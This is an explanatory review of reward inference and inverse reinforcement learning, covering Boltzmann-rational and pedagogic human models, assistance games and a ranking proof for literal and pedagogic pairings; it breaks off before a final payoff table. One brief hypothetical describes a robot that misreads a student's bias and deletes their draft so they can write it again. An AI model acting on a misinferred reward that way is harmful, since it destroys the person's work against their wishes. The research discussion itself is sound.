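# Reward inference with the wrong model of the human: literal and pedagogic demonstrators, mistaken beliefs and learned biases

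## How a robot infers what a person wants, and where the model of the person enters

Reward inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. The learner is a computer system, which researchers call a robot whether or not it has a body. It tries to recover a reward function, a rule that scores states of the world or actions by how much the person wants them. When the evidence consists of demonstrations of a task, the problem is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Researchers study reward inference because people find it hard to write down a reward function that works in every situation, but their behaviour gives many clues about what they care about.

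A robot cannot infer a person's reward function from behaviour alone. A person who walks past a café may dislike coffee, be late, or not have noticed the café. To choose among these explanations, the robot needs a human model, an assumption about how a person with a given reward function behaves. Much of the research on what happens when that assumption is false comes from Anca Dragan's group and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, both at the University of California, Berkeley. Nearly all of it uses the same few pieces of mathematics.

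### A person on a small grid

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. Take a person crossing a grid of six squares to reach a café, with a puddle in the way:

| (dry) | (dry) | (dry) |
|---|---|---|
| start | puddle | café |

The states are the squares the person can stand on. The actions are steps up, down, left and right. The transition probabilities give the chance of landing in each square after each step. On this grid every step succeeds, but on ice a step to the right might succeed with probability 0.9 and leave the person in place with probability 0.1. The reward function gives 10 for stepping into the café, −3 for stepping into the puddle, and 0 for any other step. The trip ends at the café. The discount factor, γ, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of its size. "Markov" means that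 the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the person got there.

The format applies to much more than grids. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe golf in the same terms. The state includes the hole, the score and the position of the ball, and an action is a choice of club and shot. The transition probabilities cover the uncertainty about where the ball lands, and each shot costs 1.

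From these parts one can compute how good each step is. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward that the person can expect from taking this action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The Bellman equation ties each Q-value to the ones that follow it. In the notation of Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, it reads:

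Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′. The sum runs over all next states s′, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the best next action.

From the start, only steps right or up lead to a new position. Stepping right gives a reward of −3 for the puddle and then 10 at the café one step later, so its Q-value is −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6. Stepping up begins a dry detour of four steps, the last of which gives the 10, so its Q-value is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, which is 1.29 higher.

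A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and a planner is the procedure that turns a reward function and a description of the world into a policy. The robot's human model is its guess at the person's planner. The simplest guess is the optimal planner, which always takes the action with the highest Q-value: this person steps up every time. A more forgiving guess is Boltzmann rationality, under which the person picks an action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value):

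P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better option (its inverse is the temperature). Choices are uniformly random at β = 0 and approach optimal as β goes to infinity (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021, *Human irrationality*). On the grid, a person with β = 1 starts the detour 78% of the time, and a person with β = 5 starts it 99.8% of the time. Mistakes that lose more reward are also rarer. If the puddle's penalty were 6 instead of 3, even the person with β = 1 would step into it only about once in seventy trips.

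### Running the planner backwards

If the robot doesn't know the cost of the puddle and sees the person take the detour, then under the optimal model it learns only that the cost is at least 1.71, since below that the wet route is better. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that as β goes to infinity, Boltzmann rationality reduces to constraints of this kind, which require the chosen option to score at least as high as every other.

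Many reward functions satisfy these constraints. A puddle penalty of 2 produces the same detour as a penalty of 200. If the robot does not know what the café is worth either, a reward function that gives zero to everything also fits, because it makes every route optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) calls this problem degeneracy and proposes heuristics for choosing one reward function, favoring those under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. Under Boltzmann rationality, the person's choices make reward functions more or less likely instead of ruling them in or out. With β = 1, the person goes around the puddle 57% of the time if the penalty is 2 and about 99% of the time if it is 6, so the frequency of the detour carries information about the penalty. The all-zero reward function predicts that the person chooses between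 the two routes at random, so it becomes less likely as the person keeps taking the same one.

Bayesian updating is one way to do this inversion. The robot starts from a prior, the probability it gives each reward function before any evidence. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability that a person with that reward function would have done what the robot saw, and rescales the results to sum to one. This gives the posterior:

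P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

The human model enters only through the likelihood. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that changing the model only requires changing the likelihood function. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out this approach for IRL by multiplying the likelihoods of the individual steps. This required assuming that the person is trying to collect reward rather than explore and that their policy stays fixed over time, neither of which holds for someone still learning the task.

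Psychologists use the same scheme as a theory of how people infer what others want. Baker and colleagues showed people animated figures moving through simple mazes and asked what goals the figures had. Bayesian inversion of a roughly rational planner predicted the answers well, at least for displays this simple.

Maximum likelihood drops the prior and returns the single reward function that makes the observed behaviour most probable. Full Bayesian updating often requires too much computation, and Jeon and colleagues note that much of the field uses this less demanding estimate instead. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied maximum likelihood to GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles of driving on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. The algorithm adjusts the weights on features such as road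 type, speed, number of lanes and turns until the model's expected count of each feature matches the count in the drivers' trips.

A smaller example shows how much hangs on the likelihood. A robot considers two reward functions and gives them equal prior probability. Under reward 1, route A is worth 2 and route B is worth 0. Under reward 2, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. The person takes A. With β = 1, a person with reward 1 takes A with probability e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88, and a person with reward 2 takes it with probability 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27. The posterior for reward 1 is therefore 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27) ≈ 0.77. Other human models give other answers for the same act:

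| Human model | Chance of A under reward 1 | Chance of A under reward 2 | Posterior for reward 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| β = 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| β = 5 | over 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.99 |
| β = 1, but the person has the routes mixed up | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.14 |

The person in the bottom row lands on A when aiming for B. Maximum likelihood picks reward 1 at both β = 1 and β = 5, which hides the difference in confidence, but the mix-up reverses its answer too. In this example, changing β only moves the robot between indifference and certainty, while a systematic mistake by the person reverses which reward the evidence supports.

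### Why Boltzmann rationality became the default

IRL began with the optimal model, which fails as soon as the person makes a mistake. An optimal person never steps into a puddle with a penalty of 3, so a robot that sees someone step in it once has to rule out that penalty permanently, even if the person walked around the puddle many times before. Ziebart and colleagues had this kind of problem in mind in their work with taxi data, because some earlier methods did badly when no reward function made the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), several groups with different motives arrived at the Boltzmann form at about the same time.

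The Boltzmann model caught on largely because it is convenient. One formula with one parameter can describe anything from random to perfect choice, and Ramachandran and Amir defended their version by saying that it fits their assumptions and is "easy to reason with". The model also covers far more than demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues showed that comparisons, physical corrections, spoken instructions and even pressing the off switch can all be treated as Boltzmann-rational choices from some set of options. For example, a person who presses the off switch has chosen a robot that stands still over one that carries on.

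The formula also has deeper justifications. Jeon and colleagues derive it for a satisficing person, one whose choices come on average within some margin of the best. Of all the distributions that fit this description, the Boltzmann distribution has the greatest entropy, so it builds in the fewest further assumptions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites another derivation, which assumes that a person must spend energy to find out which option is best. It also mentions an alternative, the random-utility models common in marketing research, in which people maximise a utility that fluctuates at random. The derivations show that the formula follows from modest premises, but they don't establish whether people meet those premises.

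According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most IRL algorithms still assume that the person is optimal, Boltzmann-rational, or optimal in the sense of maximum causal entropy. In the last model, which is closely related to Boltzmann rationality, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) described IRL based on this model as the most popular version.

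The label "Boltzmann rationality" is slightly loose, because Ramachandran and Amir apply the exponential to each step, while Ziebart and colleagues apply it to whole paths. Suppose three equally good paths lead to a destination, and two of them share their first stretch. The step-by-step model gives the separate path a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, whereas the whole-path model gives each a third. In the test on the taxi trips, the whole-path model's top prediction matched 78.8% of the distance driven, against 77.3% for the step-by-step model, a small but statistically significant difference.

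### Errors that all lean the same way

Under either version, a person's mistakes are random, but Shah and colleagues give an example of a systematic one. A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. The student fell for the planning fallacy, the common tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take, and did not want to lose sleep or miss the deadline. In a noisy-rational model, errors have no consistent direction, so a robot using one cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

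Assuming the wrong bias can be just as bad. Suppose the robot attributes the student's behaviour to hyperbolic discounting, an excessive weight on short-term rewards. It might then infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

Systematic errors also persist over time. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) describe a commuter who takes route A to work four days in a row although route B is shorter. If the reward function is known and fixed, a Boltzmann model still predicts route B for the fifth day with high confidence, because it treats each choice as independent of earlier ones. When the reward is unknown, the same assumption inflates confidence in the inferred reward. In the two-route example above, four trips along A at β = 1 raise the posterior for reward 1 from 0.77 to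 0.99, though a commuter acting out of habit may have chosen the route only once.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the Boltzmann model on recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The reward was known, yet in all three kitchen layouts the model predicted the players' next moves no better than random guessing. Their alternative applies the exponential to whole policies, so seeing a player's quirk once raises the predicted chance of seeing it again. It did nearly as well as a model trained on a separate set of human games. They conclude that if Boltzmann rationality cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone. That seems a little too strong, because inference only needs the true reward function to fit the behaviour better than the other candidates do, and a model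 that predicts poorly may still rank them correctly. The experiments measured prediction and cooperation, not reward inference.

Misspecification is a mismatch between the human model the robot assumes and how the person behaves. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a misspecified model may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. The robot cannot learn the right model from the same behaviour either, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's biases from what they want.

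Researchers have studied several ways the robot's model of the person can be wrong. The person may be teaching while the robot assumes they are just doing the task, or the reverse. They may be wrong about what their actions do, like a pilot who misunderstands the controls. Their planning may have biases, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, that the model omits or captures only roughly. They may be choosing from a different set of options than the robot assumes, or choosing more or less reliably than its value of β implies.

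## People behave differently when they know they are teaching

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes doing a task from showing it, using the example of a cook making chicken for dinner. The cook normally washes their hands after touching the raw meat and carries on cooking. With a beginner watching, the same cook might deliberately wash thoroughly in plain view to teach the beginner that raw chicken must not touch other food.

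In reward inference, a literal human simply pursues the reward, while a pedagogic human acts to teach an observer what the reward is. The optimal and Boltzmann-rational planners are both models of literal humans. If people start teaching when they know that a robot is learning from them, those models are inaccurate for the people robots most often learn from.

### Doing and showing on a grid

Ho and colleagues ran two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the simpler one, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals, and all of them knew which goal held the reward. People in the "do" condition earned a bonus for reaching it. People in the "show" condition earned a bonus based on how well a partner, who did not know where the reward was, did after watching their moves.

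People who were showing where a goal was took different routes from people who were just doing the task, even though arriving at the goal reveals its location by any route. One goal was up and to the right of the start, and another was at the lower right. Someone who goes right first and then up seems for much of the trip to be heading for the lower goal, so going up first is clearer. Each goal had three rounds in which the route mattered in this way. In the three rounds for the upper goal, people who were showing took the clearer route 1.82 times on average, against 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. For the lower goal, the researchers' model predicted no difference, but people who were showing swerved more often on the way there. Ho and colleagues suggest that the swerving was meant to look like a direct line to the goal.

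The other experiment gave people more to teach. The goal was a yellow tile worth 10 points, and white tiles were worth nothing. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), giving 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. Someone watching a person cross this grid can learn which colours are safe and use that on a different grid, so the demonstrator can teach the reward function and not just one route.

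Sixty people took part, but recording errors left data from 58, 29 in each condition. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure more fully. Everyone first practised on all eight reward functions, learning which colours lost them points and then applying that to a new grid without feedback. In the test they played all eight again, now knowing from the start which colours were safe, and each point was worth 2 cents. People in the "show" condition were also told that another person would watch their moves without seeing the points, then play on a new grid, and that they would receive this person's winnings as well as their own. The experimenters paid them as if the partner had played as well as possible.

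People in the "do" condition took efficient routes to the goal. Those in the "show" condition wandered through several safe colours, stayed on safe coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and went back and forth across the boundary between two safe colours.

| Average behaviour | Do | Show |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of colours visited (entropy, higher is more even) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits on coloured tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
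| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The looping stands out most, because people who were only doing the task almost never went back to a tile. Both groups scored about the same, since extra steps lost no points as long as people stayed on safe tiles. This made it easy to use detours for teaching. With a heavy tool or a moving car, every detour takes time or effort, so a demonstrator would presumably make fewer of them.

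A robot might learn better from people who are teaching even if it isn't designed to expect teaching. Ho and colleagues gave demonstrations to a standard IRL algorithm that fits a weight for each tile colour by maximum likelihood and assumes that the person is just doing the task. It recovered the true reward function better from "show" demonstrations than from "do" demonstrations, whether the paths came from real people or simulated ones. However, the researchers did not let the algorithm give any colour a positive weight. That probably helped, because without this limit the algorithm could infer that someone looping over orange tiles enjoys orange.

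### How a teacher plans

To explain these paths, Ho and colleagues assumed that a teacher imagines a literal observer, one who runs the person's planner backwards with Bayes' rule. The teacher then favours paths that would leave this observer convinced of the true reward:

P(path | reward, showing) ∝ P(reward | path)^α

The exponent α measures how strongly the teacher prefers convincing paths. At α = 0 the teacher picks a path at random, and as α goes to infinity the teacher always picks the most convincing one. The same formula describes teaching by example in general. Someone who wants to teach even numbers could show 2, 2, 2 or 2, 18, 202. Both are equally likely as random draws from the even numbers, but a learner who sees 2, 2, 2 would probably think the lesson was about the number 2.

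This version has two weaknesses. It leaves out what a path costs the teacher, and it needs a list of every path that the teacher might take, so it cannot handle very long ones. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, replaced it with a model in which the teacher plans one step at a time and earns a bonus for being understood:

teacher's reward = r + κ × [b′(true reward) − b(true reward)]

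Here r is the ordinary reward for the step, b is the probability the observer gave to the true reward function before the step, and b′ is that probability after it. κ measures how much the teacher cares about teaching, and at κ = 0 the teacher is a literal human. Without discounting, the bonuses over a trip add up to κ times the net rise in the observer's belief, so a teacher gains nothing by first misleading the observer and then correcting the mistake.

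For example, suppose that two equally long routes lead to the goal, one across an orange tile and one across a white tile. The observer initially thinks orange is equally likely to be safe or dangerous (a loss of 2 points), and everyone has β = 1. A literal human who knows that orange is safe takes each route half the time, while one who knows that it is dangerous takes the orange route 12% of the time. A literal observer who sees the human cross the orange tile therefore raises the probability that orange is safe from 50% to 81%, and one who sees the human cross the white tile lowers it to 36%. A teacher with κ = 10 who knows that orange is safe gets a bonus of 3.1 points for crossing orange and loses 1.4 points for crossing white, so the teacher crosses the orange tile 99% of the time.

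In this model, the teacher's best step depends on both where the teacher is standing and what the observer already believes. The teacher can therefore leave the same tile in different directions on different visits, which produces loops. An ordinary policy over positions does not explain this. One participant, on a round where only orange was dangerous, kept repeating particular moves between tiles as if to stress them, and the model captures that kind of behaviour.

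Ho and colleagues then compared the model with a version in which the observer learns almost nothing from the teacher's actions, so teaching is pointless. The full model fitted significantly better for seven of the eight reward functions in the "show" condition, but for only one in the "do" condition. *Communication in Action* repeated the comparison by fitting each participant separately, with the same result. The teaching model explained the "show" group far better than ordinary planning did, but gave no significant improvement for the "do" group. These results rule out the explanation that people in the "show" condition were merely acting more randomly.

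Ho and colleagues point out that the model assumes the teacher knows exactly how each step will change the observer's beliefs, which real teachers rarely do. A teacher might repeat something only because they aren't sure the observer has understood.

### Four roles

Both the person and the robot can be literal or pedagogic, and each role builds on the one before:

- The literal human pursues the reward and ignores the observer.
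- The literal robot assumes that it is watching a literal human.
- The pedagogic human acts so as to teach a literal robot.
- The pedagogic robot assumes that it is watching a pedagogic human.

Many papers call the pedagogic robot "pragmatic", a word from linguistics. If a friend says that they ate some of the pizza in the fridge, the words are true even if they ate all of it. Most listeners conclude that there is pizza left, because a friend who wanted to be helpful and had eaten it all would have said so. A pedagogic robot draws the same kind of conclusion from actions. In the example with the orange tile, it ends up with very different beliefs from a literal robot:

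| Robot | Belief that orange is safe after an orange step | After a white step |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 81% | 36% |
| Pedagogic | 99.8% | 1% |

The two robots differ most in how they interpret the step onto the white tile. The literal robot treats it as weak evidence that the orange tile is unsafe, because a person who knew orange was safe would still have chosen white half the time. The pedagogic robot treats it as stronger evidence, because it assumes a teacher would have crossed the orange tile if it were safe.

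Ho and colleagues tested in 2018 whether human observers also learn more when they expect teaching. They showed the 464 recorded demonstrations from the coloured tiles to new participants. Each person watched one demonstration, said whether each colour was safe or dangerous, and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. They started with a bonus of 15 cents and won or lost 5 cents per colour. Half of them read that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe, and the other half did not. Both groups saw both kinds of demonstration, so some observers expected teaching from a person who had only been doing the task.

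| | Odds of a correct answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator was showing | × 1.5 | + 3.3 points |
| Observer expected showing | × 1.14 | + 3.6 points |

The demonstrator's teaching and the observer's expectation of being taught both had statistically significant effects on accuracy, though the second was only barely significant. Expecting to be taught raised people's confidence as much as actual teaching did, but teaching produced most of the gain in accuracy. The interaction between the two effects was not significant, so the data don't show that expecting teaching helped only when the demonstrator was actually teaching. The results are good evidence that people can teach but weaker evidence that a learner needs to know they are teaching, so they give a robot designer fairly weak support for the pedagogic robot.

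An observer does not have to assume in advance whether a person is teaching. *Communication in Action* describes a simulated observer that infers this together with the reward. It gave more weight to teaching when it watched people from the "show" condition, and also learned more about the reward from them.

### The case for robots that expect teaching

The observers in these experiments only watched. A robot that helps with a task gives the person a stronger reason to teach, because how well it helps depends on what it has learned. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game, now also called an assistance game. The human and the robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The solution is the pair of strategies that together earn the most reward.

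Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show that demonstrating the task as well as possible is not always the human's best strategy. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. The robot starts with no information about θ. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

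A person with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. Acting alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each product, worth 1. A literal robot that sees two staples infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. These are worth 45.9 to the person, while 50 of each product would have been worth 50. The person does better to make one of each, because the literal robot then infers that they like both products equally and makes 50 of each. The person loses 0.02 on their own work but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

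If the robot expects optimal demonstrations, the person's best response is therefore not to give one. A person who understands the robot makes two staples only if θ is below 41/92, or about 0.446, and two paperclips only if it is above 51/92. A robot that knows the person is choosing this way can also do better, by taking "one of each" to mean that θ lies between those two values rather than that it is exactly 0.5. Ordinary IRL's assumption that demonstrations are optimal is therefore wrong in this game, even when the person is perfectly rational.

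*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) combined this game with psychologists' models of how people choose and teach. In one example, a person and a robot are cooking. The person wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that they want salad. The person then waits when they could have added spinach. Unlike a literal robot, a pedagogic robot infers from this that the person wants soup, because someone who wanted salad and was trying to make that clear would have added the spinach.

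Working out such strategies takes a great deal of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that one can convert the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent cannot see part of the state. The hidden part is the human's reward function, and the robot has to plan over every belief it might form about that function. The conversion treats the human and the robot as one planner that picks a rule for the human, with one action for each reward function the human might have. The coloured tiles example has four moves and eight reward functions, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible rules in a single state.

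Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update for Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that because the human already knows the reward function, the human's best move for a given robot plan can be worked out separately for each reward function. On the coloured tiles, this shortcut requires evaluating 8 × 4 = 32 combinations instead of 65,536 rules. It also works for humans who are not perfectly rational, such as Boltzmann-rational ones. In the larger problems that the shortcut made solvable, the human's strategy included teaching, and the robot earned more reward by interpreting it as teaching. But planning over beliefs is still too slow for a robot to do while working with someone, according to Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*.

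### Teachers and learners in simulation

Another way to avoid this planning is to train the teacher and the learner by reinforcement learning. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, did this with two simulated robot arms and three coloured blocks. There were 35 possible goals, such as having the blue block close to the green one. Suppose the green and red blocks already lie side by side, with the blue one further away. If the teacher moves the blue block to the green one, the goal could have been to have blue near green or blue near red, but moving the green block to the blue one shows that it was blue near green.

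A naive teacher in this study learned only to reach the goals. A pedagogical teacher earned an extra reward whenever it could correctly infer its own goal from its own movements. In situations that the researchers had chosen for their ambiguity, the naive teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous 64% of the time and the pedagogical teacher's 9% of the time. The researchers paired both teachers with two kinds of learner, and measured how often the learner inferred the right goal:

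| Teacher | Learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Literal | 31% | 75% |
| Pedagogical | Literal | 50% | 80% |
| Naive | "Pragmatic" | 61% | 76% |
| Pedagogical | "Pragmatic" | 69% | 85% |

The pair in the bottom row did best, and its lead was largest when demonstrations were scarce. But the "pragmatic" learner earned a reward for inferring its own goals from its own movements, just as the pedagogical teacher did, and Caselles-Dupré and colleagues say that it had no model of the teacher, so it is not a pedagogic robot in the sense of the four roles. With 100 demonstrations, its advantage over the literal learner was larger under the naive teacher, who wasn't teaching, than under the pedagogical one. The literal learner's rise from 31% to 50% is the clearer result. Ho and colleagues also found, with people, that a learner benefits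 from teaching even if it does not expect it.

### One round of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, who is also the first author of the study with the soup, make a stronger argument for the pedagogic robot. They describe situations in which a literal robot cannot learn what the person wants however clearly the person acts, and in which a pedagogic robot can learn it from a single action. They number the levels of reasoning, and these match the four roles:

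| Level | Role | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | Literal human | Works towards the goal as if alone |
| R1 | Literal robot | Updates its beliefs as if watching H0 |
| H2 | Pedagogic human | Chooses actions by how R1 would respond |
| R3 | Pedagogic robot | Updates its beliefs as if watching H2 |

Their example is a small building task in which two blocks are already in place, the human adds one, and the robot adds the last. In structure A, both added blocks go at the side. In structure B, one goes at the side and the other on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

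Suppose the human wants A, but the robot gives A a probability of only 20%. The human puts a block at the side. A perfectly rational literal human who wanted A would always do this, and one who wanted B would do it half the time. R1 therefore raises the probability of A to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3. B is still more likely, so R1 puts the last block on top and builds the wrong structure. If the human had started with the top, R1 would have given B a probability of 1. The human therefore has no move that leads to A, and the same is true whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below one third. A higher β does not help, because the calculation already assumes a perfectly rational human.

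H2 considers how R1 will respond. A person who wants B should put their block on top, because that removes R1's uncertainty, while a block at the side leaves some. A person who wants A should still put their block at the side. The two goals now lead to different actions, so R3 becomes certain of A when it sees a block at the side. The human can correct the robot whatever the robot believed at the start, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot corrigible.

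They prove that one round of this reasoning is optimal for the whole game if each goal has actions that distinguish it from the others and the human does no worse at the task by using them. The building task meets the second condition because a person who wants B can place the two blocks in either order. The office supplies example does not, because the person had to give up a little of their own output to send the right signal. The method also takes little computation, which grows only in proportion to the number of goals, human actions and robot actions.

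The certainty also depends on the teacher being almost perfectly rational. Suppose the robot again starts with a 20% belief in A, and H2 expects a fairly noisy response from R1 (a β of 1 for the robot). If the human's β is 5, a block at the side raises R3's belief in A to 71%, enough for it to build the right structure. If the human's β is 1, the belief reaches only 31%, and R3 builds the wrong structure, as R1 did. The result can be worse when H2 expects R1 to be more reliable, because R1 then builds B almost whatever the human does, and H2 has less reason to prefer one action over another. For initial beliefs below one third, the human's β has to grow exponentially with the robot's.

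A literal human, who isn't thinking about the robot, puts their block at the side half the time when they want B, and R3 then confidently builds A. This criticism goes back to a reanalysis of the coloured-tile demonstrations that compared the possible pairs of humans and robots. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the pedagogic robot responds more to what the person does, whether or not its model of the human is accurate, and that this gives the person more control over the outcome. This is true for a person who knows how the robot will interpret their actions, but the building task doesn't show that the robot's greater responsiveness helps anyone else. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac support their argument with calculations, not with tests on people.

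### What teachers think the robot is learning

H2 teaches R1, a learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule after every action. Real people have to guess how a robot learns, and they seem to guess from how it behaves. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots and compared when each robot actually learned with when it appeared to learn. Some of the robots followed a script and learned nothing during the session, but their gaze or responses looked like signs of learning. People still adapted to them by exaggerating their movements and changing the timing of their demonstrations.

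The robot's visible behavior also changed what people chose to demonstrate. In one of the studies, the robot learned only after the session, but in one condition it moved to a new position between demonstrations. People who taught the moving robot cared more about giving it varied examples than people who taught one that stood still. When robots gave no sign of what they had learned so far, people tended to repeat similar demonstrations.

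Dallas and colleagues describe their review as preliminary. They drew the studies from a single reference list, and the studies differ in many ways besides the timing of the learning. None of this work measures reward inference directly, but it bears on the assumption behind the pedagogic robot. Ho and colleagues' participants believed that they were teaching another person, and could reasonably guess how that person would interpret a loop over two safe colours. Someone who teaches a robot may try just as hard to be understood but have the wrong idea of how it learns. A robot that assumes they are teaching a literal Bayesian learner will then misinterpret what they do.

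## Which mistake is worse: taking a teacher literally, or taking a non-teacher for a teacher

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares two mistakes a robot can make when learning from a person. It can treat a teacher as someone who is only trying to reach a goal, or treat someone who is only trying to reach a goal as a teacher. The paper uses the example of a person who can reach a goal by crossing some grass or staying on the pavement. The robot already knows that walking on pavement is always fine, and it watches the person to learn whether walking on grass is too. If it is, both routes suit the person equally well.

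A literal human takes each path half the time if grass is fine, and always takes the pavement if it isn't. Suppose the literal robot initially considers both possibilities equally likely and the person takes the pavement. The robot's probability that grass is fine falls to (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3.

A pedagogic robot draws a stronger conclusion, because a teacher would probably have crossed the grass to show that it is fine. How much stronger depends on how the robot assumes the teacher chooses. In the simplest version of the theory, the teacher picks each path with probability proportional to the belief in the truth that it would give a literal robot. If the grass is fine, a literal robot would believe so with probability 1 after seeing the teacher cross it, and 1/3 after seeing the teacher take the pavement. The teacher therefore crosses the grass with probability 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4.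 If the grass is not fine, the teacher always takes the pavement. A pedagogic robot that sees the person take the pavement therefore believes the grass is fine with probability (1/4)/(1/4 + 1) = 1/5. If it assumes that teachers always cross the grass when they can, that probability drops to 0.

| Robot | How often it expects someone to cross when grass is fine | Belief that grass is fine after seeing the pavement route |
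|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Pedagogic, teacher favours the grass | 3/4 | 1/5 |
| Pedagogic, teacher always signals | 1 | 0 |

Each robot draws the right conclusion when the human is the kind it expects. With a teacher who always signals, the literal robot's conclusion is too weak, because it still gives a probability of 1/3 to something the teacher has ruled out. With a literal human, the pedagogic robot's conclusion is too strong, because it gives a probability of 1/5 or 0 when the correct answer is 1/3.

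These errors don't matter if the robot only has to name the more likely possibility, because all three robots give the same answer. But they can matter if the robot then has its own errand to run. Suppose crossing the grass earns 3 points if grass is fine and loses 1 if it isn't, and taking the pavement earns nothing. Crossing is worthwhile if the robot thinks the probability that grass is fine is above 1/4. After seeing the person take the pavement, the literal robot crosses and both pedagogic robots stay off the grass.

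### A ranking of the four pairs

Milli and Dragan prove a result about every task of this kind. They treat learning from a person as a common-payoff game, in which the human and the robot always receive the same payoff. U(H, R) is the payoff when the human follows policy H and the robot follows policy R. The payoff can be the reward the robot later earns, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or the accuracy of the robot's guess about the reward function.

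H0 and R0 are the literal human and robot, and H1 and R1 are the pedagogic ones. (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac number every role separately, so R1 in their paper is the literal robot.) The proof depends on how each role responds to the one before it:

- The robot makes a best response, which means that no other robot policy would do better with the human it expects: U(H, BR(H)) ≥ U(H, R) for every R. The literal robot is the best response to the literal human, and the pedagogic robot is the best response to the pedagogic human.
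- The human makes an improving response, which means that the new policy does at least as well with the current robot as the old one did: U(IR(R0), R0) ≥ U(H0, R0). The pedagogic human is an improving response to the literal robot.

The condition on the human is weaker because people rarely find the most informative demonstration possible. They can teach badly, as long as teaching doesn't make things worse. The payoffs then have this order:

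U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. R1 is the best response to H1, so R0 cannot do better with H1 than R1 does.
2. H1 is an improving response to R0, so R0 does at least as well with H1 as with H0.
3. R0 is the best response to H0, so R1 cannot do better with H0 than R0 does.

The robot has the wrong model of the human in the second and fourth pairs. A literal robot with a teacher therefore never scores lower than a pedagogic robot with a non-teacher. The same argument works for deeper levels of reasoning, such as a human who teaches a pedagogic robot.

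The errand on the grass follows this order. The payoffs below are averages over the two possibilities, that grass is fine and that it isn't:

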